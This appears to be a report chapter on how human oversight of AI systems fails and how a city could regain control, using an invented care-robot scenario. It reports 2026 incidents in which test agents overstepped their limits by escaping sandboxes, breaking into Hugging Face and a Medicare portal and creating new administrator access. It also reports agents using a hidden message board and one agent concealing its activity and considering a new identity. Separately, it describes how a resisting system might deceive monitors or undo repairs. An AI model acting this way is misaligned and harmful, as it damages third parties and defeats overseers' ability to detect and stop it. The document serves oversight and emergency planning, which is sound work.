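Residents could instead have a more direct say in the system's goals. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one result. Researchers can then test the rule with the criteria they use for voting systems. In the city, residents might rank punctuality, low cost and human company, and the operating company would have to set dispatch's priorities accordingly. This would let people change a goal without waiting for an election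 and separate care from the other issues on a ballot. But someone would still have to write the list. If the operating company left human company off it, even a fair count would show only how residents weigh punctuality against cost.

A useful safeguard would let any councillor, or a large enough group of residents, add an option that dispatch could not remove. The council would also need its own staff to estimate what the option would cost. For human care visits, the staff would have to know how long it takes to wash someone, how far a carer can travel in a morning and which residents cannot wait. The city's care office used to know this, but when the robots took over, it stopped keeping its own list of who needs insulin.

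## Which forms of oversight fail first

A form of oversight fails when using it would no longer change the outcome. This can happen years before anyone tries to use it, so a city may have lost several safeguards that still exist on paper. In the invented city, the care office could no longer plan human visits once its list of patients went out of date, but nobody noticed until a councillor asked for such a plan.

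Which safeguard fails first depends on whether people lose control through a sudden malfunction, slow dependence or active resistance by the system. Nobody has observed any of these in a whole society, so any claim about the order in which safeguards fail is an inference from partial cases.

### How safety engineers look for hidden failures

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is safety engineer Nancy Leveson's account of why accidents happen. It treats a factory or a city as a set of control loops and an accident as a loss of control in them, so an accident can happen even if every component works as designed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure based on STAMP for finding hazards in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies both to systems that contain AI.

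Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, through which commands, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe, and finally they look for the reasons. Take the council's power to withdraw the dispatch system's permission to open front doors:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
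|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The council doesn't know that robots are opening the wrong doors, or it fears disrupting the hospital |
| Someone gives it when it isn't needed | After a false alarm, a robot can't reach a resident who has fallen |
| It comes at the wrong time | The robots already have tonight's door codes |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The council restores the permission after a quiet week, before engineers have found the fault |

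Some of these failures start with people rather than the machine. Barrett and colleagues list several reasons why people might not stop a system even when they know they should. People may need its revenue or services, powerful investors may object, or those in charge may have staked their reputations on it.

Control can also decay without an accident. Organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and the people in charge may not update their understanding of a system that has changed. Several weaknesses can then build up until some event exposes them together. Leveson thinks investigators are wrong to concentrate on that event instead of on what allowed control to decay.

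STPA doesn't give probabilities or show which safeguard will fail first. Barrett and colleagues also studied only one simple loop, in which people control an AI system that is already operating. They left out interacting AI systems, layers of regulators, and people who use AI to help them supervise, all of which a real version of the city would probably have.

### What each safeguard needs

To infer which safeguards would fail first, it helps to compare how quickly each has to work, what it relies on, and whether people would notice if it failed.

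| Safeguard | Time it has to work | What it relies on | Would people notice its failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' answers | Seconds to minutes | Enough staff, a network, and accurate information from the robot | Usually, because robots wait, but not if staff approve requests without reading them |
| Stopping the robots | Seconds to hours | A button or a network, and people willing to accept the disruption | Rarely, until someone tries it |
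| Manual fallback | Hours to days | Practised people, tools and up-to-date lists | Only in a drill or a breakdown |
| Routine checks | Days to weeks | Inspectors who know the work and choose visits at random | Hardly, because fewer checks find fewer faults |
| Regulators and courts | Weeks to years | Evidence, often from the company | Partly, because some delays are public |
| The council's legal authority | Months to years | Everyone who has to carry out its orders | Not easily, because meetings and votes continue |

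A sudden fault puts the most strain on safeguards that must work quickly. Gradually increasing dependence weakens the safeguards whose loss nobody notices, since few people defend a safeguard if they can't see it weakening. A system that resists oversight gains most by corrupting information, because nearly every other safeguard relies on it.

### When many robots fail at once

When many robots suddenly develop the same fault, the supervisors' ability to answer requests will probably fail first. In the city's bad hour, they receive more than five times as many requests as they can handle. If they answer in order of arrival, a robot that requests help one minute into the fault waits over four minutes, and one that requests it after ten minutes waits about 44. Remote help therefore fails almost immediately for a resident whom a robot is holding halfway out of bed. At that point the council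 can still order a stop, and its remaining carers know how to do the work.

The San Francisco blackout only partly fits this order, because a Waymo car got in a fire crew's way before the cars' requests for help surged.

Other faults could reverse the order. If the network fails, requests for help and remote stop commands fail together, and no queue forms for the supervisors. If thousands of robots have the same wrong map and can't detect the error, they will go to the wrong places without alerting the supervisors. The supervisors' capacity therefore fails first only if the robots can detect the problem and report it.

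### When people come to depend on the system

If control is lost through slow dependence, routine checks and manual skill will probably go first. Checks are easy to cut because when they work, nothing goes wrong, and they seem wasteful. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that relax safety rules after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may just have been luck.

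Suppose the council halves its 300 random checks because they found nothing wrong. The inspectors' reports will look as good as before, but the council will have the same chance, about 5%, of missing 320 bad visits a day as it used to have of missing 160.

People lose manual skills as the checks decline, and each loss makes the other worse. An inspector who has never washed a frail person may not recognise when it is done badly. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that skill could start to fall within months, but doesn't establish that it did.

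The stop still works, but as the carers leave, the council needs stronger evidence of harm before using it. Formal legal authority should last longest, because it is easy to keep and the operating company needs a lawful customer to sign its contract. In Robodebt, for example, a court could still rule against the method after years in which decisions on individual cases had left the scheme running.

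But by the definition used here, even this authority can fail long before it disappears, on one goal at a time.

Some cases point to a different order. English courts began presuming that computers worked correctly at about the time the Horizon prosecutions began, so a legal protection disappeared near the start. A council could also give up legal protection early by signing a 20-year contract while it still employed all 2,000 carers. Skill may also last longer than the staffing table suggests, because people who leave one employer can work elsewhere. Klarna, for example, could hire when it needed people again. The original order is most plausible for a service with one main employer, such as the city's care service.

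### Detecting and stopping AI agents in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how long people took to detect unauthorised activity and how long they took to stop it.

| Incident | Activity began | The organisation running the agents noticed | The activity stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert on 19 July, connection found on 20 July | Evaluation stopped on 20 July, last identified version of the models shut down on 29 July |
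| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | No sign of continuing access when OpenAI reviewed it |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |

OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when some of them got onto the internet and, looking for answers to the tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The software developer Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator access to several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

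OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using a shared software server as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking evaluation, but they advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, after another alert that day. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents found another way onto the internet a day later.

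Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company found the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI reported stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

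Detection took far longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, gives the time as 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time.

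OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. The company then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the email. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, so other intruders may have been able to exploit it for nearly three months. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

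The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took much longer to detect its agents' unsanctioned behaviour than to stop the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. General security monitoring raised the alert because nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents' evaluation.

In these cases people took days or weeks to detect the activity, but a day or less to stop a run after the decisive alert. Removing every risky version of a model can take longer. OpenAI shut down another version of the models on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

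Three incidents are too few to establish typical times, and these figures probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found yet. The incidents also involved software agents in tests and research, not robots or an AI system that controlled a society. Nobody relied on these agents for food or care, so stopping them caused little disruption. In the city's eighth year, people might detect a problem within an hour and then argue for weeks about whether stopping the robots would do too much harm.

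### When the system works against oversight

If a system resists oversight, people will probably lose reliable information about it first. If it hides what it is doing, they may never order it to stop, whereas an open refusal would give them a reason to cut its power. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI system that manipulates the information going back to its controllers. It could also interfere with the check on who is giving orders, so that it treats a genuine controller as an impostor.

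AISI saw a small example of such concealment. When someone publicly challenged an agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The same incident also provides evidence against this order. The agent had tried to get around restrictions by sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and this triggered the alert.

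OpenAI's agents were conspicuous too. Their heavy use of the shared server made it unavailable on 4 July, and staff had by then known about the message board for weeks. But OpenAI reports that the board's significance was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Human judgment therefore failed while the information was still available. People misjudged it and did not get it to those who could have acted on it.

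A capable system could also directly prevent people from stopping it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create new administrator access. Cancelling a stolen password would not have kept them out, because they could create another. An agent with this ability might be able to keep operating even when its supervisors can see what it is doing.

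None of these agents clearly set out to resist human control. OpenAI and AISI both explain the behaviour as persistence in pursuing a task, and AISI isn't sure when its agent understood that its targets were real. The incidents are better evidence of how people miss warnings than of how a system determined to deceive them would act, and a system that hid well enough would leave no incident to study.

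### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a warning method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. It distinguishes an indicator, a kind of behaviour that could signal loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. It proposes seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to cooperate.
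- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or influencing operators.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** gaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation.
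- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour during use.

Five warning levels show how serious the evidence is, and Level 0 means normal operation. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large.

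By these criteria, the world had probably reached at least Level 2 by late 2026. Eurasia Review reports that on 9 October Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models, several of them during regular use, though with minimal real-world impact.

The AISI run is hard to classify. It took place in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the agent manipulated and deceived people, arguably acquired accounts it had no permission to create, and hid its actions. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the run is Level 4.

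In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), framework co-author Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. AISI contained its agents within an hour, so on this test the case belongs below Level 4. Reversibility is a more useful test than the number of indicators because it concerns what people can still do.

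But all seven indicators describe how AI systems behave, and none measures what people have lost. If the dispatch system never deceived anyone and followed every order it could, the city could stay at Level 0 even as all its carers left. Barrett and colleagues partly fill this gap by recommending regular audits of the controls and a review whenever the system changes. They also treat the absence of such checks as a warning in itself.

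### Signs that people could track now

A regulator or council could start measuring several signs of failing oversight before any system reaches a high warning level:

- **Waiting time in the worst hour,** rather than the average over a year.
- **Work that people can still do by hand.** An unannounced trial would show how many visits the carers could make tomorrow, which a staff list can't.
- **Random checks per 1,000 visits.** A fall in the number of faults means little if the number of checks has fallen too.
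- **Disagreements between records.** Door counters and robot logs that increasingly disagree point to a faulty sensor, a false log or both.
- **Time to detection, and who noticed.** If outsiders regularly find problems first, the company's own monitoring is failing.
- **Time to withdraw a permission everywhere.** Eurasia Review recommends measuring this across the whole deployment and reassessing a system whenever it gets a new model, tool or permission.

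Some of the data already exist, such as the dates in incident reports and California's figures on remote help for stopped cars. For most of the other signs, a regulator would have to demand the figures or run the tests itself.

People also have to act on a warning, which is difficult if most warnings are false. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm goes off in 90% of dangerous runs and 2% of harmless ones. Then only about one alarm in 23 is genuine. Staff who investigate alarms every week will get used to finding nothing, and they may dismiss a genuine alarm.

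A laboratory can respond by stopping every run that raises an alarm until someone senior has reviewed it. This would interrupt 22 harmless runs for each dangerous one, which is reasonable if an interruption wastes only a few hours of computing. The city could follow the same rule only while it had enough carers to cover each false alarm.

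## Regaining control in the first days

Suppose one of the alarms in the invented city's sixth year is real. On a Monday morning, 60 people report that care robots left front doors unlocked overnight. Inspectors find residents in bed and unwashed, although the dispatch system has logged their visits as completed. The council has 500 carers left and can't tell whether it faces a bad software update, an intruder, or a system working against it.

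The city now has to recognise the event, declare an emergency and settle who commands. The commander needs a way to give orders that dispatch can't block, and then has to isolate the dangerous parts of the system, keep residents alive without those parts and check that the orders took effect. The early steps do little harm even if the alarm is false, so officials can take them on weak evidence, but isolating parts of the system can hurt people.

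### Recognising and declaring the emergency

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising a loss of control. Detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, so the people a system harms may have to notice the problem first. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's executive, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Anthropic's account, the tip went undetected for 72 days.

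Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a definition of a control incident for companies that train and test AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breach its operator's limits, but not actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. This suits those companies, but a city that used the definition as a trigger would have to find out who was responsible before it could respond. The council would do better to set a threshold based on effects, such as door counters contradicting more than 1% of a day's visit logs.

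Some responses have to start before anyone declares an incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control. These are automatic interruptions, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a US government workshop warned that failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to have such measures.

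In the city, a breaker could switch one district's robots to their degraded mode, and if the alarm were false, a few carers could cover the interrupted visits. A breaker for the whole city would interrupt about 670 visits an hour, and only about 170 carers are on shift to cover them. Automatic stops therefore make sense for a district, but a person should decide whether to stop robots across the whole city. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm would do too much damage.

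He also counts gradual dependence as accidental loss of control, though his remedy works badly for it. A breaker can end a runaway interaction between machines by separating them, but interrupting a service that people have come to depend on causes the harm they fear.

### Command and communications

Five councillors can't manage an emergency by voting every hour. The law could name a commander and two deputies in advance, list what they may stop, and end their powers after 72 hours unless the council renews them. Gruetzemacher wants more senior people to authorise more drastic steps. For example, the commander could disconnect the care robots on her own authority but would need the council's consent to cut power to a district. The operating company would also have to name someone who must answer her calls, so that she doesn't wait on hold as San Francisco's dispatchers did.

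*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which about 50 officials and analysts played advisers to a US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

The players wanted to prepare for conflict with China if it had attacked, but wanted its help if an AI system had gone rogue, and they couldn't do both. They found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The city's commander could likewise withdraw dispatch's permission to open doors at night before she knew why the doors were open.

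Players in every run wanted to shut down particular machines instead of all of them. They doubted the government could do this, because it would need to know which machines were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. They also thought the United States had neither a plan for such a crisis nor the means to carry one out. These are informed judgments about a scenario the researchers designed, so they are better evidence of what officials think they lack than of how a real response would go.

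The players also asked for secure communications. If the city's phones use a network that dispatch manages, the commander needs radios that work without it, printed contact lists and a fixed meeting place. Her staff also need a way to confirm that an order is hers, such as code words exchanged in person, because an AI system might imitate her voice. She also has to reach residents, and those who can't use a phone may need someone to knock on their door.

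### What governments have rehearsed

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour session with more than 50 experts.

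Larger exercises have focused on conventional cyberattacks. In late 2026, about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries spent seven days defending virtual copies of their own countries' systems. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that one of the two Irish teams lost its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and that AI played an oddly small part in the exercise.

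Britain plans its largest domestic defence exercise in decades for 2027, with ministers and hundreds of officials taking part over several days. OilReview's *Велика Британія проведе найбільші за десятиліття навчання із захисту критичної інфраструктури* (2026) adds that the government has put a widespread digital failure on its list of national risks. The government based this scenario on the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which disrupted more than 8 million Windows computers. The scenario is probably the closest official counterpart to a frozen dispatch system.

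AI companies are also preparing privately. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts power, water or telecommunications. But a discussion or simulation of a blackout can go well without showing whether staff could run a real service by hand.

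### Isolating parts of the system

The harm continues if the commander isolates too little, but isolating too much also causes harm. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend a whole system unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident has spread. It is also easy to isolate too little. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same US workshop that isolating one computer may not contain an AI agent, because the agent can use many tools and connected services. Officials would also have to cancel the passwords and keys that the agent can use elsewhere.

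| Step in the city | What it stops | What residents lose | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to open doors at night | New entries | Help after a fall at night | Codes the robots already have |
| Disconnect care robots from dispatch | New orders and software | Changes to the day's visits | A fault already in the robots |
| Shut down dispatch's computers | The system running there | Coordination of cars, deliveries, care and part of the water supply | Copies elsewhere |
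| Cut a district's power | Most fixed equipment | Heating, lifts and medical devices | Robots running on batteries |

Gruetzemacher's rule is to take a step only if the incident threatens about as much damage as the step would cause, which resembles the threshold for pressing a stop button. Better preparation reduces the damage a step would cause, so the commander can act earlier if, for example, the hospital has generators and the carers have paper lists.

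The choices would be much worse if the system had spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three extreme measures: using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to attack the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. The explosions would have uncertain effects on the AI, cripple infrastructure that people need, and risk nuclear war. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult and would disrupt essential services, and a capable AI might find ways around it. The specialised programs are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

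Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but thought they would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. His pessimism would therefore apply to a dispatch system that had copied itself abroad, but not to one in two known buildings.

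### Two recoveries by hand

Ukraine's grid operators lost control of part of their network on 23 December 2015. Attackers who had spent months inside the computers of regional electricity distributors used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled the devices that connected control rooms to the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls.

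The operators sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that power was back everywhere within one to six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. The quick recovery depended on breakers that people could operate by hand on-site and crews who knew how to do it. Zetter noted that many American grid systems lacked such a manual backup.

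The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its computer network after the NotPetya malware spread through it on 27 June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Meanwhile, employees handled shipments manually, and volume fell by only about 20%. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

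Maersk's staff were skilled and worked hard, but they could not restore the company's network without a copy of the data that controlled who could log in to it. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, NotPetya had wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken its server offline before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees carried a hard drive to Britain by plane.

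Neither Maersk nor the repair crews in Ukraine faced an adaptive opponent that ran the whole society. The attackers in Ukraine had planned ahead to slow the repairs, but they had no power over the crews' vehicles, fuel or families, and they couldn't stop a worker from closing a breaker by hand. NotPetya spread automatically and did not adapt when Maersk began to rebuild. Maersk could also rely on airlines, phone networks and suppliers that still worked. In the city, however, dispatch assigns the cars that would bring the carers and the deliveries that would supply them. The two cases are good evidence that people can restore a damaged service quickly if they have kept tools, skills and a clean copy, but we can learn little from them about what people could do if a system used every other service against them.

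### Withdrawing the care robots in batches

The city's 8,000 care robots each give two hours of help a day, the work of 2,000 carers on eight-hour shifts. The remaining 500 can replace only 2,000 robots at a time, so if no resident is to miss a visit, technicians have to inspect the robots in four batches. Suppose they need two days for each batch:

| Days | Robots under inspection | Inspected robots at work | Uninspected robots at work | Visits a day by uninspected robots |
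|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 3–4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 5–6 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 7–8 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone gets a daily visit, but most robots keep working under a system that nobody yet trusts. Over the eight days, uninspected robots make 48,000 visits. If the emergency came in year 8, the 200 remaining carers could replace only 800 robots at a time. Inspection would take ten batches and 20 days, and uninspected robots would make 144,000 visits in that time.

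The commander could instead stop all 8,000 robots at once. If technicians still inspected 2,000 every two days and the carers worked throughout, residents would miss 12,000 visits a day for the first two days, 8,000 a day for the next two and 4,000 a day for the two after that, or 48,000 in total. These are the same visits that uninspected robots would make under a staged withdrawal.

More technicians would shorten a total shutdown but not a staged one, because the carers' capacity limits its pace. With enough technicians to inspect every robot in the first two days, residents would miss 24,000 visits in a total shutdown. Carers could reduce the harm further by spending half an hour with each resident instead of an hour, which would double the number they reached. They could also go first to the people who need insulin or can't get out of bed, but the care office no longer keeps a list of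 them. The city could print one every week, which would be among its cheapest preparations.

### Malfunction or resistance

If the cause is a malfunction, staged withdrawal is usually better than a total shutdown. Suppose one missed visit in 200 leads to serious harm, and a faulty robot causes serious harm on one visit in 2,000. A total shutdown would then harm 240 people and a staged withdrawal 24. Technicians may also find the fault in the first batch and correct it everywhere within a day. If the robots were dropping people, a total shutdown could easily be the less harmful option.

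If the system resists inspection, the past rate of harm would be a poor guide to what it might do next. It could behave well whenever technicians are watching and learn from the first batch what they look for. It could also undo their repairs overnight, using its permission to install software. It would have eight days to act through thousands of robots in people's homes.

Suppose such a system would seriously harm 5,000 people during a staged withdrawal, but a total shutdown would prevent this and harm only the 240 who miss visits. If r is the probability that the system is resisting, a total shutdown causes less harm on average when:

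24(1 − r) + 5,000r > 240

This is true when r is above about 4%. If a total shutdown stopped a resisting system only half the time, r would have to be above about 9%. All these figures are invented, but if the possible harm is this large, the commander should consider a total shutdown long before she is sure that the system is resisting.

Gruetzemacher seems to advise the opposite, since he recommends gradual escalation against an adversarial system and quick circuit breakers for accidents. He wants each measure to be proportionate to the danger and authorised by the right people. But each small step would also warn a resisting system and give it time to prepare. He also describes a short window in which an escaped system still depends on computers people can find. In the city, where a total shutdown would be harmful but survivable, the commander has good reason to move through the early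 steps quickly.

On Monday morning she doesn't know which case she is in. As a compromise, she could disconnect all the care robots from dispatch and let them repeat Sunday's visits from memory, without new orders or software, while the first batch goes for inspection. This works if the fault is in dispatch and the robots can follow a stored schedule. If last night's update put the fault in the robots, it will continue during these visits.

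### Checking the orders and restarting

Staff have to check that each order was carried out without relying on dispatch's records, for instance by counting the withdrawn robots in the depots. If the check itself stops working, the commander should treat that as a warning. The US practices of October 2026 call for shutdown policies in case monitors fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

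Restarting robots too early can undo the work of cleaning them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a threat from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat puts people back where they started. If technicians clean 2,000 robots and reconnect them to a faulty dispatch system, that system could reinstall the fault the same night. Inspected robots should therefore stay disconnected until the dispatch system has also passed inspection, even though they will be less useful in the meantime.

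Under the US practices described in the National Law Review, operators should also rebuild from verified copies, repair the weakness the agent exploited, and test the monitors and shutdown controls. They should preserve enough evidence to replay the incident and check whether the new controls would have caught it. Technicians who wipe a robot to get it back to work quickly may destroy the record of what went wrong. The city could keep 20 robots from different districts untouched, and five carers could cover the 40 visits a day those robots would have made.

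Replaying an incident works best for a fault that behaves the same way each time. A resisting system might do something different, or leave a dormant copy that starts again once people reconnect the network. Gruetzemacher thinks that keeping the containment in place until people have replaced the equipment would almost certainly work, but he doubts that a society would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential. The city could replace dispatch in less extreme circumstances, but the 500 carers would have to keep filling the gaps until something else could assign the visits.

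## Rebuilding human government

Once technicians have inspected the last care robot, the invented city is out of immediate danger, but the council still can't govern it. Only the operating company understands the dispatch system, many of the visit logs are false, and 500 carers can't do the work of 2,000. If the council simply reconnects everything, it will be as exposed as it was before the emergency. To regain lasting control, it needs records it can trust, people who know the work, institutions that can make decisions, and companies and machines that carry out its orders.

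### What has to work again

The council should correct its records first, because it can't plan visits or settle disputes with false ones. It can't rely on dispatch's list of residents, so someone has to visit all 16,000 people who receive care. If an interview takes half an hour and 100 clerks each do 16 a day, they will finish in ten days. They can compare the answers with hospital and pharmacy records, but this only helps where those records didn't come from dispatch. The council should also mark the old logs as unreliable, so that nobody uses them in court as the Post Office used Horizon's figures.

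Training people takes much longer. Suppose each experienced carer can train one newcomer a year while continuing to work, so that the number of carers doubles every year:

| Carers left when rebuilding starts | Years until the city has 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 |
| 200 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 6.6 |
| 0 | Never, without outside help |

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, base a mathematical model on the similar assumptions that people need some capability and practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. They calibrated it to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold for losing human capability. MIT describes an economic model with a comparable tipping point, in which AI agents that give very accurate answers discourage people from learning for themselves. This also reduces the knowledge that everyone shares, so highly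 accurate AI can leave people worse off than moderately accurate AI.

These are models, and nobody has observed a society crossing either threshold. A real city could also recruit carers from neighbouring cities, unless those cities had dismissed theirs too.

Trainees could still use AI, but what they learn depends on how they use it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Randazzo and others, in which management consultants who gave AI only selected subtasks improved in their own field, while those who handed over both the analysis and the judgment gained no new skills. A trainee carer could therefore decide how to lift a resident before she sees the robot's suggestion.

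The council needs its own staff to draw up options, but it also needs a way to make sure its decisions reach the robots. A new contract could give it a working copy of the software, the keys to install changes, and the right to bring in another operator. The council could test whether its orders get through by giving a small one, such as visiting 20 named residents before nine, and sending inspectors to their homes. If the robots don't come, the council can find out who or what blocked the order before it has to give a more important one.

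### Which proposals still work after control is lost

Researchers have mostly proposed ways to keep people in control, rather than ways to restore control after people lose it. Some of these measures would still work after that loss, but others depend on abilities that people would no longer have. The last column of the table is inferred from what each measure requires.

| Measure | Who would act | Main cost | Could people still adopt it after losing control? |
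|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum human participation | Legislatures and councils | Slower decisions and more staff | Yes, but it achieves little until the people involved are competent |
| Tests of reversibility | Each organisation, with outside auditors | Drills and spare staff | Yes, for any service that people can safely take over for a while |
| Setting society's main goals slowly | Governments and international bodies | Delay | Only if people can still set goals |
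| More suppliers, with stricter duties for the largest | Regulators | Higher prices | With difficulty, if only one supplier is left |
| Limits and taxes on AI | Legislatures, preferably in many countries | Lost output | With difficulty, because the government needs the companies it would tax |
| Better democratic procedures and AI delegates | Legislatures and public bodies | Research and new technical risks | Partly, if people have AI they can trust |

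Moon and Boudreaux want the minimum human participation in each field to depend on what that field needs for legitimacy and reversibility. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the human share of decisive coalitions as one measure of AI risk. Starting tomorrow, the city could require two people to approve every change to the care timetable, but if neither has ever planned a day of visits, they will probably approve whatever dispatch proposes.

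A reversibility test would reveal that weakness. Moon and Boudreaux say that an organisation can reverse course only if it maintains human expertise, institutional knowledge and ways for people to deliberate. Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that the team was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. For the test, the city's staff could plan and deliver all the care in one district by hand for a week. A district with 500 daily visits would need 63 carers, which the city can spare only by leaving robots to do more elsewhere. Passing would show that people can run one district, but not that they could run all of them at once.

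Chin and colleagues recommend that humanity as a whole set goals gradually, so that people have time to see whether a new goal benefits them. They mention the United Nations' development goals and climate treaties as existing ways to set shared goals, and suggest that the slowness of these processes may be an advantage. This is good advice for a decision that will bind people for generations, but it is less useful if people are losing influence every year, because the current system keeps running while they deliberate.

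They also want society to rely on more than a few AI companies. According to an estimate they cite, three companies held 88% of the market for business access to large language models by late 2025. Their precedent is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators sort the most important banks into five classes, require larger capital buffers in the higher ones, and keep the top class empty to deter banks from growing into it. An AI company's duties could similarly increase with its importance. In the city, a company that ran only deliveries might pay for a small reserve of human staff, while one that also ran care and water would pay for a much larger one. But a second supplier adds little protection if it uses the same underlying model, since one fault could affect both.

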